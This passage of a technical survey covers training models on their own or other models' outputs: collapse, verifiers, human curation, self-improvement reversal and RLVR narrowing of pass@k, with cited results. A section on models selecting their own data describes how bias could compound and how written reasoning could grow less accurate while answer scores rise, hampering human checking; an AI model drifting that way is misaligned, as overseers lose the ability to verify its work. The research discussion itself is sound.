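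Estimates of rare events are worse. If an event happens 0.1 times per observation on average, the formula Jangjoo and colleagues derive for the settled loop puts the fitted mean below 0.01 about half the time. The real data keep the event from disappearing permanently, but the model may almost never produce it for long stretches.

Prior beliefs built into the fitting method can also prevent collapse in some of these models, but not always. With the prior that Jangjoo and colleagues tried for the Poisson model, the mean still fell to zero unless outside data was added. The result also assumes that each model's outputs are faithful samples. *Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning* (2024) proves that when sampling favours outputs that are already probable, one output eventually dominates a closed loop from almost any starting point.

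King's College London reports similar behaviour in restricted Boltzmann machines, another fairly simple class of model, and says the group hopes to test larger neural networks. Jangjoo and colleagues acknowledge that such networks operate in a very different regime. For now, the finding is a good reason to keep some fresh human data in every generation, but it doesn't suggest that a tiny amount is enough for an accurate model.

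### What a verifier adds

A model's unchecked outputs contain no information about the world beyond what went into the model. Checking them with a verifier can add information, because the verdict also depends on an answer key, the behaviour of a running program or the rules of a proof system.

Suppose that a share p of a model's attempts are correct. A checker accepts correct attempts with probability a and incorrect ones with probability b. Among the accepted attempts, the odds of being correct are

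p/(1 − p) × a/b.

If 40% of attempts are correct, the odds start at 2 to 3. A checker that accepts 90% of correct attempts (a = 0.9) and 10% of incorrect ones (b = 0.1) multiplies those odds by nine, to 6 to 1, so about 86% of the accepted attempts are correct. This checker misjudges one attempt in ten but still more than doubles the share of correct examples. Each of its verdicts provides about half a bit of information about whether an attempt is correct. If a and b are equal, the verdicts provide no information, and the share stays at 40% no matter how many attempts the checker rejects.

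Checking an answer is often easier than producing one. Finding the factors of 8,051 by trying the primes in order takes 23 divisions, but confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. The difference between how well a model can judge answers and how well it can produce them is called the generation–verification gap. Where the gap is large, even a model's own judgments can improve its training data, because training on the answers it judges to be good teaches it to produce more like them. The improvement should stop once the gap closes. Selection also fails where the model's judgment shares the mistakes in its answers, because the model then accepts the errors that most need removing about as often as it accepts correct answers. An outside verifier is valuable mainly because it doesn't share those mistakes.

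A verifier can choose only among the attempts a model makes. In the die example, a checker could reject a reported roll of 7 but could not restore the missing 2. Verifiers are therefore best at removing consistent errors, the fault that the strong-collapse theorem describes, and human data are best at restoring missing cases. A developer who keeps only one of these safeguards is still exposed to the problem that the other addresses.

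Where no answer key exists, real data can do some of the checking. Wu, Lakdawala and colleagues (2026), in *Let Training Guide Selection*, estimate how each synthetic example would change the model and compare this with the average change that real examples produce. When a batch of synthetic examples looks unusual by this measure, they discard the outliers in it. They tested the method on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories:

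- Training on real images alone gave 76.0% accuracy.
- Adding every image from a generator called FLUX raised this to 80.3%.
- Discarding about a quarter of those images with the new method added another 0.6 points, while discarding as many at random added almost nothing.

FLUX was presumably trained on far more images than CIFAR-100 contains, so its synthetic images added outside information, and this was not a self-training loop. Filtering made a bigger difference in an industrial system for ranking advertisements. Compared with training on real data alone, adding all the synthetic data raised prediction error by 0.211%, while adding only the filtered data lowered it by 0.096%. The researchers treat a change of 0.02% as significant in such systems.

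### How much unchecked output a model can tolerate

Du, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training*, looked for a practical limit on the use of synthetic data. They fine-tuned Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters on five tasks, including mathematics, programming and factual questions. A fine-tuned model then wrote new examples, and the researchers used them unfiltered as 0% to 50% of the next training set. They ran this process for one to three iterations.

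With up to 20% synthetic data, scores stayed within 3% of the baseline. Beyond 30%, they fell by 8% to 15%. Mathematics scores fell most and commonsense scores least, and the largest model tolerated about twice the synthetic share that the smallest did. Dohmatob and colleagues found that larger models did worse on generated stories, but that effect appeared only with tens of billions of tokens, far more than fine-tuning uses, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

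The 20% figure is a rough guide at best. About 180 of the roughly 300 training runs used a single model size and a single iteration, and only about 60 continued to a second or third. Du and colleagues also report that a model's confidence becomes unreliable two to three generations before its accuracy drops, which is hard to establish with three iterations at most. Because synthetic examples apparently replaced human ones, some of the decline may be due to the loss of human data.

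The limit also doesn't apply to checked data. Du and colleagues put the synthetic share in STaR, the reasoning method described earlier, at around 15%, well within their safe range. But the model wrote all the reasoning in STaR's main training loop, and its accuracy still rose, presumably because checking answers against the key removed many of the mistakes. The share of synthetic data probably matters less than whether anyone checked it.

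### A small model that learned from its own unchecked text

A check is not always needed, at least in the short run. In *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026) had language models generate about 5 million tokens with no prompt, only the marker that begins a text. They then trained models on this text at a very low learning rate, with no verifier, teacher or human data. The lead author also led the research on Model Autophagy Disorder.

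Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, improved on tests of reasoning, mathematics and code after training on its own text. An equal amount of general text from a public multilingual collection did not produce the same gains. The model's own text also helped it more than text from three other models. The next best source was Qwen2.5-7B, a larger model from the same series, followed by Qwen3-8B, which is more capable but was trained differently. Text from Llama-3.2-1B often made Qwen2.5-0.5B worse.

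The researchers suggest that this training brings out abilities the model already has, and that it works only when the text is compatible with the model. Text unrelated to a mathematics test helped as much on that test as text that resembled it, so resemblance to the test can't explain the ranking. Predictability can't explain it either, because two sets of text that were almost equally hard for the student to predict had opposite effects. But the researchers didn't measure compatibility directly, and they treat it as a hypothesis.

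On grade-school mathematics problems, the most varied text produced an early gain that faded with further training. The same procedure didn't improve Llama-3.2-1B at mathematics and made it considerably worse at code. The study ran for only one generation, so it doesn't contradict the theory of what happens over many generations.

Nearly all of these studies measure average error or benchmark scores, which don't show whether the models became more useful to people. In a further experiment with Pythia models, Alemohammad and colleagues found that self-training preserved or improved benchmark scores while exact recall of memorised passages fell by more than 95%. The models also gave lower probabilities to the words that actually came next in those passages. Losing this recall is helpful if the passages are private or under copyright, but not if someone wants the exact wording of a poem or a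 statute.

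## The case that measured skill rises while usefulness falls

On the third view, we should expect losses that benchmarks miss, like the Pythia models' loss of recall, even when the training loop checks answers well. Selection improves whatever the selection rule rewards, and nothing in the loop protects the rest. The rule that filters wrong answers out of the training data also gradually removes anything correlated with a slightly lower chance of acceptance.

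The mathematical argument is simple and holds up well for graded selection, but not for a check that only accepts or rejects. In experiments, models' outputs become less varied as their scores rise, but there is much less evidence about whether people find those models less useful.

### How selection changes what it doesn't measure

Suppose a model produces output y with probability p₀(y), and a selection rule keeps y with probability r(y). If the next model learns the kept outputs exactly, its probability for y is proportional to p₀(y) × r(y). Each further round multiplies by r(y) again, so after t rounds

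p_t(y) ∝ p₀(y) × r(y)^t.

Small differences in which answers a checker keeps compound over rounds of training. Suppose a tutoring model gives terse solutions half the time and full working the other half. The checker keeps all the terse solutions but only 90% of the full ones, perhaps because long answers sometimes exceed a length limit. After one round the split is 53% to 47%, a change that would be easy to miss. After 20 rounds the ratio of full to terse solutions is 0.9^20, or about 0.12, so the split is about 89% terse to 11% full.

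Suppose half of students can learn from a solution with full working but only a fifth can learn from a terse one. Over those 20 rounds, the acceptance rate rises from 95% to 99%, while the share of students who learn from a typical answer falls from 35% to 23%.

More generally, one round of selection changes the average of any property u of the outputs by

Cov(r, u) / E[r],

where the covariance is taken over the current model's outputs. If u is r itself, the covariance is a variance, which can't be negative, so the acceptance rate never falls. For any other property the change can go either way. Usefulness rises too if useful outputs are more likely to pass, and early in a loop they probably are, since most rejected outputs are simply wrong. The danger comes later, when nearly everything is correct and the remaining differences in acceptance have more to do with length, style or format.

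This derivation assumes that the rule stays fixed, that each model learns its data faithfully, and that no outside data enters the loop.

### When the check only accepts or rejects

If r(y) is always 0 or 1, then r(y)^t equals r(y), so the first round removes every rejected output and later rounds change nothing. Two correct answers that start at odds of three to one stay at three to one. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) calls the result the filtered model and proves that it is the closest to the original of all distributions containing only accepted outputs. An exact yes-or-no check therefore can't by itself explain why a model would settle on fewer correct answers. There are several other possible causes.

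A check that passes or fails each answer keeps a larger fraction of attempts from methods that succeed more often. If a method works in 90% of the model's attempts, the check keeps 90% of them. A perfect learner would reproduce only the successful attempts, so the method's share of attempts would fall once and then hold steady. Real models keep making mistakes, so a harder method's share may fall in every round.

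The settings used to generate text can also narrow a model, even without any selection among its outputs. Developers often sample at a "temperature" below 1, which makes probable words even more probable. At a temperature of 0.75, the software raises each probability to the power 4/3 and rescales. If a model chooses between two words with probabilities of 60% and 40%, and each new model learns exactly from the previous model's samples at this temperature, the split reaches about 85% to 15% after five rounds.

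Reinforcement learning adds a cause of its own. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse an idealised learner that can adjust the probability of each final answer separately. For two answers A and B, they show that

d/dt log(p_A / p_B) = p_A × a_A − p_B × a_B,

where a is an answer's advantage, meaning its reward minus the model's current average reward. If both answers are correct, their advantages are equal, but the more probable one still gets the larger update. Suppose the model starts with A at 30%, B at 20% and a wrong answer at 50%, so that A makes up 60% of the correct answers. The equations put A's share at about 69% once accuracy reaches 90%, and at about 83% once it reaches 99%. The drift slows down as accuracy improves, because the advantage of a correct answer shrinks towards zero.

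Sinha and colleagues propose dividing each reward by how often its answer appears. On a grid with four equally rewarded regions, standard training ended up in one, while training with this correction found all four.

Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original model, which should determine the choice among equally correct distributions. In theory, as the penalty gets weaker, the best possible model approaches the filtered model. Dymetman argues that this fails for real models, which can't eliminate all invalid outputs. In his toy example with three valid outputs and two invalid ones, one candidate model nearly preserves the original balance among the valid outputs and is valid 93% of the time. Another puts 88% of its probability on a single output and is valid 98% of the time. If the penalty is weak enough, the concentrated model scores better on the training objective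 because its gain in validity outweighs its loss of balance.

All of these arguments concern simplified models, so whether verifiers narrow large ones is a question for experiments, including later studies that measure pass@k.

### When people do the selecting

Human preferences are rarely all-or-nothing, so the compounding formula fits them better. Image generators such as Midjourney typically offer four versions of a picture, and users pick one to enlarge. The JourneyDB dataset consists of images chosen this way, so a developer who trains on it is training on model outputs that users selected, even though the developer designed no selection rule.

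Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) model this process in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. A user sees K outputs and picks one with probability proportional to e^r, where r is now a score for how much users like the output. When K is large, each round multiplies an output's probability by e^r, up to a constant, so after t rounds the probability of output y is proportional to p₀(y) × e^(t·r(y)). The average of e^r rises in every round by at least an amount proportional to its variance, and the variance shrinks to zero. In the limit, only the outputs with the highest score are left, and they keep their original odds relative to each other, just as they do under an exact check.

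The formula also describes reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of training a model on people's preferences. This method normally penalises the model for moving away from the original, and t rounds of curation are equivalent to applying it with a penalty weight of 1/t. Each additional round therefore lets the model move further from the original.

Ferbach and colleagues tested this with a generator trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. In each round they generated 50,000 images and used a score to select 2,500 to keep. When the score was a classifier's probability that an image showed an aeroplane, the generator ended up producing almost nothing but aeroplanes. They then scored images by the classifier's confidence in its most likely class, which seemed neutral between classes. The class proportions still became more and more unequal, presumably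 because the classifier is more confident about some classes than others. Selection had changed the balance of classes even though nobody had chosen to favour any of them.

Real data helped a good deal. With two real images for every selected synthetic one, the classes stayed roughly equal, and the average score still rose before levelling off. When users choose among four options, however, the theorem limits how far the model can move from the original data only if synthetic examples make up less than a quarter of the training set. In similar experiments, *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that a limited amount of real data did not protect a model from users who deliberately chose misleading examples.

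These results assume that preferences are fixed. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when users' tastes drift towards whatever the model produces. In a loop without outside data, an output that is common and well liked enough at the start eventually takes over, and users' preferences come to match it. Which output takes over depends on the starting point. If every round includes a large enough share of reference data, the loop instead settles into the same stable state from any starting point.

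In the collapsed state of this model, users give the remaining output the highest possible score. A developer who tracked only approval ratings would therefore see only improvement, even though many users may be worse off by the standards they began with.

### Selecting by several preferences at once

Falahati, Amiri and colleagues (2026) reply in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* that curation narrows a model only if everyone wants the same thing. They use the same kind of loop but draw one of two preferences at random for each selection, the first with probability q and the second otherwise.

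Suppose one group of users likes only landscapes and another likes only portraits. If the landscape group makes 40% of the choices, and each choice includes enough options, about 40% of the selected images will be landscapes, even if landscapes had become rare. The share of landscapes therefore recovers whenever it falls below 40%. But if a developer averaged the two groups' preferences into a single score instead of applying them separately, the images with the highest average would take over.

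The proof needs several conditions:

- The outputs that each preference rates highly must form separate groups, and the original model must already produce both.
- Outputs outside these groups must lose ground in every round.
- Each preference must give little reward to the other's favourites, an effect the paper calls leakage.
- Neither preference can be too rare relative to the leakage.

κ measures the leakage, from 0 for none to 1 for complete overlap. If κ is the same in both directions and the first group's share settles, it settles between (q − κ)/(1 − κ) and q/(1 − κ). With q = 0.5 and κ = 0.1, that is between 44% and 56%. With q = 0.1 and the same leakage, the lower limit is zero, so the theorem can't rule out that a preference held by a tenth of users disappears.

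The experiments on CIFAR-10 bear out the general idea but also show how fragile the protection is. Falahati and colleagues measured the entropy of the generated classes, which is easier to interpret as an equivalent number of equally common classes:

| Preferences used | Entropy (natural logarithm) | Equivalent number of classes, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.03 | 1.0 |
| Two, applied 30% and 70% of the time | 0.04 | 1.0 |
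| Two, applied 40% and 60% of the time | 0.79 | 2.2 |
| Two, applied equally | 1.10 | 3.0 |
| Five, applied equally | 1.69 | 5.4 |

A preference that governed 30% of the selections had almost no lasting effect. With little leakage, the theory would predict a split near 30/70, which has an entropy of about 0.61. Either the leakage was larger than it looks, or training a real generator adds pressures that the theory leaves out.

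The distance between preferences also affects how varied the outputs remain. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 with two preferred answer lengths, answer lengths stayed more varied the further apart the two targets were. In simulations with two bell curves, preferences that were close together produced a single compromise.

Even with five preferences, the generator kept the equivalent of only about half the classes. Selecting by several preferences protects the qualities those preferences cover, but the original worry was about qualities left out of the selection rule. The method is therefore a good answer to the claim that curated loops must collapse, and a partial answer to the claim that they lose what developers don't measure.

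### Self-improvement reversal

*Progress or Regress?*, by Wu and colleagues, reports the best-known experiment supporting this view and introduces the term "self-improvement reversal" for cases where a model's benchmark scores rise while broader abilities, such as producing varied solutions, decline.

They worked with LLaMA-2-7B, Mistral-7B and LLaMA-3-8B on commonsense questions, two sets of mathematics problems and short programming tasks. Each model first trained on the reference solutions. It then wrote 50 answers to every training problem, the researchers marked them against the known answers, and the next round of training used the results. They compared three methods:

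- Iterative fine-tuning trains the model only on its correct answers.
- Iterative preference optimisation pairs correct answers with incorrect ones and trains the model to favour the correct ones.
- The combined method alternates between the two.

All three methods raised pass@1, usually for four or five rounds before the gains levelled off. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Mistral-7B rose from 61.8% to 68.9% with fine-tuning, 71.0% with preference optimisation, and 72.8% with the combined method.

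The researchers then looked at the problems that later versions of Mistral-7B solved but the first version had missed. The first version solved nearly all of these when given up to 64 attempts. The loop had mainly made the model more likely to give answers it could already produce.

To measure variety, they again drew 50 answers per problem and computed the share of distinct word sequences, the average difference in meaning between answers, and the share of distinct equations. All three measures fell under every method, among both correct and incorrect answers.

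This is more narrowing than an exact yes-or-no check would produce, and selection may not be the main cause. The researchers drew the training answers at a temperature of 0.75 and excluded the least probable words. As the earlier calculation shows, such settings can narrow a model considerably in five rounds. The loss of variety among incorrect answers fits this explanation at least as well as it fits selection. The study doesn't include a control loop that trained on unfiltered answers or one that sampled at a temperature of 1, either of which would help to separate the causes.

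The results on harder problems were mixed. Wu and colleagues tested the models trained on GSM8K on algebra problems at five levels of difficulty. Fine-tuning and the combined method lowered overall accuracy, while preference optimisation raised it. They argue that this gain came from easier problems at the expense of harder ones, because the gap between the easiest and hardest levels widened. The wider gap doesn't establish that the model got worse at hard problems, because they measured it relative to the score on the easiest level. If accuracy rose from 60% to 66% on easy problems and from 20% to 21% on hard ones, the relative gap would grow from 67% to 68%, even though the model had improved on both.

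A further test applied the combined method to LLaMA-2-70B, which is ten times larger. Variety fell again, but accuracy on the harder mathematics problems rose. So the loss of variety doesn't seem limited to small models, though the loss of accuracy on unfamiliar problems may be. Later work has examined such losses skill by skill.

All of these models are old by the standards of 2026. More importantly, the study includes no judgments from students, programmers or anyone else about whether the later models were less useful to them. Someone who wants one correct answer to a school problem is probably better off with the 72.8% model, but a teacher looking for several ways to explain the problem may not be. The experiment gives good evidence of narrowing, weaker evidence of losses on other tasks, and no direct evidence about performance that matters to people.

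### Models trained on each other's outputs

The differences between models can also disappear. Web pages contain text from many companies' models, so a new model trained on them will usually learn from its competitors' outputs as well as its predecessor's. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026) studied this in *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, using small language models from the OPT and Llama 3.2 families.

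In the main experiment, one model started with science questions and the other with school mathematics problems, and both also trained on a shared collection of books. In each generation, the models wrote new text, which went into a common pool without being filtered for correctness. Each model then trained on 12,500 examples drawn from its original data, the pool, or an equal mixture of the two.

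The table shows how the Llama models changed over 15 generations. The losses are for the version with 1 billion parameters, and lower is better. Similarity compares the two models' answers to the same prompts, and 1 means they are equivalent by this measure.

| Measure | Original data only | Half generated text | Generated text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science model's loss on science | 2.8 → 2.9 | 2.8 → 2.9 | 2.8 → 3.0 |
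| Mathematics model's loss on mathematics | 1.2 → 1.2 | 1.2 → 1.3 | 1.2 → 1.9 |
| Science model's loss on mathematics | 2.0 → 2.5 | 2.0 → 1.4 | 2.0 → 1.8 |
| Mathematics model's loss on science | 3.7 → 4.2 | 3.7 → 3.0 | 3.7 → 3.0 |
| Similarity of answers on science | 0.73 → 0.70 | 0.73 → 0.88 | 0.73 → 0.86 |
| Similarity of answers on mathematics | 0.88 → 0.79 | 0.88 → 0.93 | 0.88 → 0.94 |

When half the training text was generated, each model got much better at the other's subject and hardly any worse at its own. Each model's text carried information from data the other had not been trained on, so the gain is consistent with the principle that unchecked outputs contain no new information. Meanwhile, the two models' answers became more alike.

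Some of that convergence is part of the gain. Two models that have both learned mathematics should agree more about mathematics, and agreement on correct answers is harmless. Convergence becomes a problem if the models also come to share mistakes or a single way of explaining things, because a second model would then be a less useful check on the first. The similarity measure doesn't distinguish between these cases. A benchmark that tests one model at a time can't detect the convergence, and every score in the middle column could look acceptable to the developer.

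Vu and colleagues point out that their theory covers only linear models and that the pool, unlike a real web crawl, contained no new human writing. Such writing would probably slow the convergence, though the experiments don't test this.

### When a model selects its own data

In the formulas above, the selection rule comes from outside the model. If the model also decides which data to keep, its preferences become the rule, and the rule can change in every round. In their 2023 research agenda, *Supervising AIs Improving AIs*, Pope, Dudney and Engeler tentatively judge that letting AI systems improve their training data is riskier than letting them improve training algorithms, because a model's behaviour depends mostly on its data.

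One of their examples is a model that cleans its own training set by removing texts it finds factually implausible. If the model has a slight bias against some group of people, it will discard favourable texts about that group a little more often than hostile ones. The next model learns from the remaining texts, becomes more biased and discards more of the favourable ones. A fixed rule would change the ratio of favourable to hostile texts by the same factor in every round, but here the factor grows, so the change can speed up. The same could happen to writing styles if a model rewrites text to match a narrow idea of good prose.

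The agenda also describes "semantic drift", in which a model's words gradually stop meaning what people mean by them. For example, a model might reach correct final answers more often while its written reasoning becomes less accurate. A score based on final answers would still go up, but people would find it harder to check the model's work or give useful feedback.

Pope and his co-authors offered these as predictions and reported no self-training experiments to test them. They did propose a way to look for changes that nobody thought to measure. Researchers would collect texts from a model before and after training, group them by topic with a clustering algorithm, and have another model label each group. If 90% of the texts in a group labelled "positive statements about geese" came from the later model, training might have made it more positive about geese. Or it might only have made the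 model mention geese more often, since a group of negative statements could show the same imbalance. They also warn that clustering algorithms often group texts by trivial quirks of phrasing, and may put praise and criticism of the same thing together.

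## Does rewarding correct answers reduce the range of problems a model can solve?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) often narrows the range of problems a model can solve. The trained model is more likely to be right on a single attempt, but given a few hundred attempts per problem, the model that training started from (the base model) often solves more problems. This loss appears to be real but often small on average, and it seems to come from the usual training methods rather than from rewarding correct answers itself. In theory, a check that only accepts or rejects answers doesn't make a model settle on fewer of the correct ones.

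### Estimating pass@k

The obvious way to measure pass@k is to let a model make k attempts at each problem and count the problems it solves. The result depends a lot on luck, so researchers usually collect a larger number of attempts, N, and calculate how often a random selection of k of them would include a correct one. If c of the N attempts are correct, the estimate is

1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k),

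where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of selections that contain only wrong attempts. Suppose a model gets 2 of 10 attempts right. There are 252 ways to choose 5 attempts, and 56 of them miss both correct ones, so the estimated pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 78%. This estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions equals the true value. Simply putting the observed 20% success rate into 1 − (1 − p)^k gives 67%, and that method is too low on average.

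Several of the studies below set both k and N to 256. The estimate for each problem is then 1 if any attempt succeeded and 0 otherwise, so a single lucky attempt counts as much as 256 correct ones.

Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k at larger k, so which model scores higher depends on k. Suppose a base model has a 10% chance of solving each of 100 problems on any attempt, so its pass@1 is 10% and its pass@50 is 99.5%. After training, it solves 60 of the problems 95% of the time and the other 40 never, so its pass@1 is 57% and its pass@50 is 60%. The trained model scores higher for up to eight attempts, after which the base model does.

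### Base models catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. RLVR models did better with few attempts, but their base models overtook them, usually after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of university-level quantitative problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its RLVR version when each had 128 attempts.

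A model can reach the right number through bad reasoning, and more attempts make that more likely. To check this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the school mathematics problems that were hardest for each model among those it solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. A similar check on AIME 2024 covered fewer than ten problems per model. Programming results are harder to dismiss as luck, because a guess will almost never pass a full set of tests.

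They conclude that RLVR makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already generate, much as Wu and colleagues found for Mistral-7B in their work on self-improvement reversal. Training on a stronger model's solutions did enable a model to generate new ones.

### Gains and losses behind the average

A model's pass@256 can fall even if it learns to solve new problems, as long as it loses the ability to solve a larger number of others. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, therefore tracked individual problems. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 competition problems, going through the set 20 times, and gave each version of the model 256 attempts at each of 976 other problems. The base model solved 711 and failed 265. The final model solved 38 of the 265 but no longer solved 152 of the 711.

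Chance must account for some of these changes. A problem that a model solves once in 500 attempts will often count as solved in one round of 256 attempts and unsolved in the next. But if training had changed nothing, chance would produce about as many gains as losses, so it can't explain 152 losses against 38 gains.

The experiment is good evidence of losses but fairly weak evidence of gains. If a model solves a problem five times over two rounds and its true success rate stays the same, all five successes will fall in the later round only about 3% of the time. Only 3 of the 38 gains involved five or more correct attempts, whereas the base model had solved 32 of the 152 lost problems at least five times.

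The researchers attribute the losses to overtraining. If a model solves a problem in one of eight training attempts, and that is its true success rate, its pass@256 on that problem is already practically 100%. More training on the problem can't expand the range of problems the model solves, but it can still make the model's answers more alike. Averaged over two benchmarks, pass@256 fell from 79.7% for the base model to 75.2% after five passes through the data and 70.6% after 20. About half of that drop came in the last 15 passes, which raised pass@1 by only 0.4 points.

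When the researchers instead trained the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's on both benchmarks. A gentler version, which gives rarely solved problems more weight, raised pass@1 on OlympiadBench from 28.5% to 37.1% and left pass@256 unchanged at 78.5%. Its gain in pass@1 was smaller than that of standard training, which reached 39.6%. The study used one model size and ran each method once.

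### How a rare solution disappears

Todd Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, attributes the losses to the small number of attempts at each problem during training. GRPO, the most common training method in these studies, samples a group of attempts at a problem, often eight, and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If the model has a 1% chance of solving the problem on each attempt, all eight fail 92.3% of the time (0.99^8). Every reward then equals the average, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

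At that rate, the problem comes up about 13 times on average before any attempt succeeds. Meanwhile, training on other problems changes the same weights, which may make the rare solution even less likely before it is ever rewarded.

Zhou's results fit this explanation. On Omni-MATH, a set of competition problems, three GRPO runs raised pass@1 from 10.2% to an average of 25.1%, while pass@256 barely changed, from 69.1% to 68.3%. But among problems the base model rarely solved, pass@256 fell by 39 points. Keeping the trained model close to the base model on problems where all eight of the base model's attempts had failed raised overall pass@256 to 73.0% and pass@1 to 29.0%.

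It is clearer which problems a model loses the ability to solve than how many. Zhou reports an average of 654 lost problems among the rarely solved ones but only 201 among all problems. These counts are hard to reconcile because the first group is part of the second. The experiments also used only one model family.

### Lost before the first calculation

A model might stop producing a solution because it can no longer carry it out or because it no longer starts it. In *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, Zhou and Li (2026) used Countdown to distinguish these possibilities. In this game, the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 4, 5, 7 and 9 make 24 as 4 × 9 − 7 − 5. A program can list every valid solution, so they could measure coverage, the share of all solutions that a model found in 320 attempts per problem.

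In one run, coverage fell by 67%, from 33.7% at training step 50 to 11.1% at step 275, while pass@1 rose from 5.1% to 28.5%. Coverage also halved on the 58 problems that the model could solve at both steps, so the fall wasn't only due to failures on hard problems. The base model's coverage was only 9.7%, mainly because it rarely gave answers in a valid format, so the 67% fall is from an early peak. In a GRPO run on a related model, coverage fell by 43% between an early and a late version.

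The researchers then measured the probability each model assigned to the valid solutions on the program's list. In the first run, each token before the first arithmetic operation became about 90 times less probable on average, while each later token became about 1.3 times less probable. In the GRPO run, the shift in log-probability was 11 times larger before the first operation than after it.

The model could still finish many of the solutions it no longer tended to start on its own. When the researchers supplied only the first number and operation, such as "4 ×", the late model completed a solution beginning that way 21.2% of the time, compared with 1.8% without the hint. The early model did so 11.3% of the time with the same hint, so this ability had improved during training.

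Asking the model for a different method barely increased coverage. Mixing the early model's weights into some of the late model's layers raised coverage from 11.1% to 15.2% without lowering pass@1, but this recovered only part of the coverage that training had removed.

A similar change appeared in ordinary mathematics. On a school problem about cookies, Qwen2.5-7B worked backwards from the final number in 10 of its 59 correct answers. After RLVR, it never worked backwards in 64 attempts, and in 53 of them it set up an equation instead. Even if all 64 answers were correct, a pupil who hasn't learned algebra would be worse off with this change.

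### Entropy collapse and its remedies

Many researchers study this narrowing through entropy. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 models with up to 32 billion parameters for 2,400 steps. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the improvement in scores came in the first 200 steps. Entropy then approached zero and scores levelled off, a pattern known as entropy collapse.

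Their results closely followed the formula

R = −a × exp(H) + b,

where R is the score, H is the average entropy per token, and a and b are constants fitted to each model and dataset. We can think of exp(H) as the number of equally likely tokens that the model is choosing between. As it falls towards 1, the score approaches a ceiling of b − a. With invented values of 0.2 for a and 0.7 for b, a fall from 1.5 tokens to 1 would raise the score from 40% to 50%, and the model could then improve no further.

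The formula doesn't prove that a lack of entropy causes the plateau, because both curves would also flatten if the model had learned what it could from the training problems.

Entropy falls because rewards mostly reinforce tokens the model was already likely to choose. Suppose the model gives two tokens probabilities of 90% and 10%. Rewarding the first might shift them to 95% and 5%, which lowers entropy from 0.47 to 0.29 bits. Rewarding the second might shift them to 80% and 20%, which raises entropy to 0.72 bits. Cui and colleagues show that the change depends on the covariance between a token's log-probability and how far its reward exceeds the average. Entropy falls when this covariance is positive, and it stayed mostly positive throughout training.

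Entropy collapse may also affect people who only ask for one answer. According to *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025), models with more severe collapse are worse calibrated, so their confidence is a poorer guide to whether they are right. Collapse is worse when training problems are scarce. In *HEALing Entropy Collapse*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) reduced it by adding commonsense questions to small sets of problems from medicine, physics and programming.

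One remedy is to reward entropy at every token, but Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PAEC*, point out that this bonus raises the probability of unsuitable words and that much of it goes to words that don't affect the solution. Even a small increase in unsuitable words adds up over a long answer. If the bonus raises their probability by 0.1 percentage points at each position, about 39% of 500-token solutions will contain at least one as a result. In a single run by Zhou, such a bonus raised pass@256 from 68.4% to 70.8% but lowered pass@1 from 25.0% to 22.9%.

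Methods that encourage entropy more selectively look better. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) found high entropy at words that connect steps of reasoning, such as "because" and "however", and where models checked or corrected themselves. PAEC encourages entropy mainly where the model's probability is split between plausible tokens. On five mathematics benchmarks, a small model trained with PAEC averaged 41.6% under majority voting, which uses the most common answer, compared with 35.5% with GRPO.

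Cui and colleagues instead limit updates to the tokens with the highest covariance. The *Recipe* for this method in the documentation of verl, an open-source training library, reports average gains over GRPO of 2.0% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4% for a 32-billion-parameter one. Neither these averages nor majority-vote scores show whether the model can still find rare solutions, since a majority vote can improve while rare solutions disappear.

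### Narrowing is common but not inevitable

The table compares models before and after training. The MATH-500 results come from Yuan, Chen and colleagues, the Omni-MATH results from Zhou, and the rest from Zhou and Li. "Before" means training step 50 for Countdown and, for OLMo-3, the version already trained on worked examples and preferences.

| Training | Test | pass@1 | pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|
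| GRPO | MATH-500 | 64.5% → 77.5% | 96.2% → 93.0% (k = 256) |
| With more weight on rarely solved problems | MATH-500 | 64.5% → 75.6% | 96.2% → 96.6% (k = 256) |
| GRPO | Omni-MATH | 10.2% → 25.1% | 69.1% → 68.3% (k = 256) |
| GRPO, kept near the base model on risky problems | Omni-MATH | 10.2% → 29.0% | 69.1% → 73.0% (k = 256) |
| PPO, a related method | Countdown | 5.1% → 28.5% | 59.6% → 38.5% (k = 256) |
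| RLVR applied directly to Qwen2.5-7B | Six mathematics benchmarks | 37.9% → 51.0% | 75.4% → 76.0% (k = 64) |
| RLVR as the last stage of OLMo-3 7B | Six mathematics benchmarks | 50.8% → 61.3% | 78.4% → 82.8% (k = 64) |

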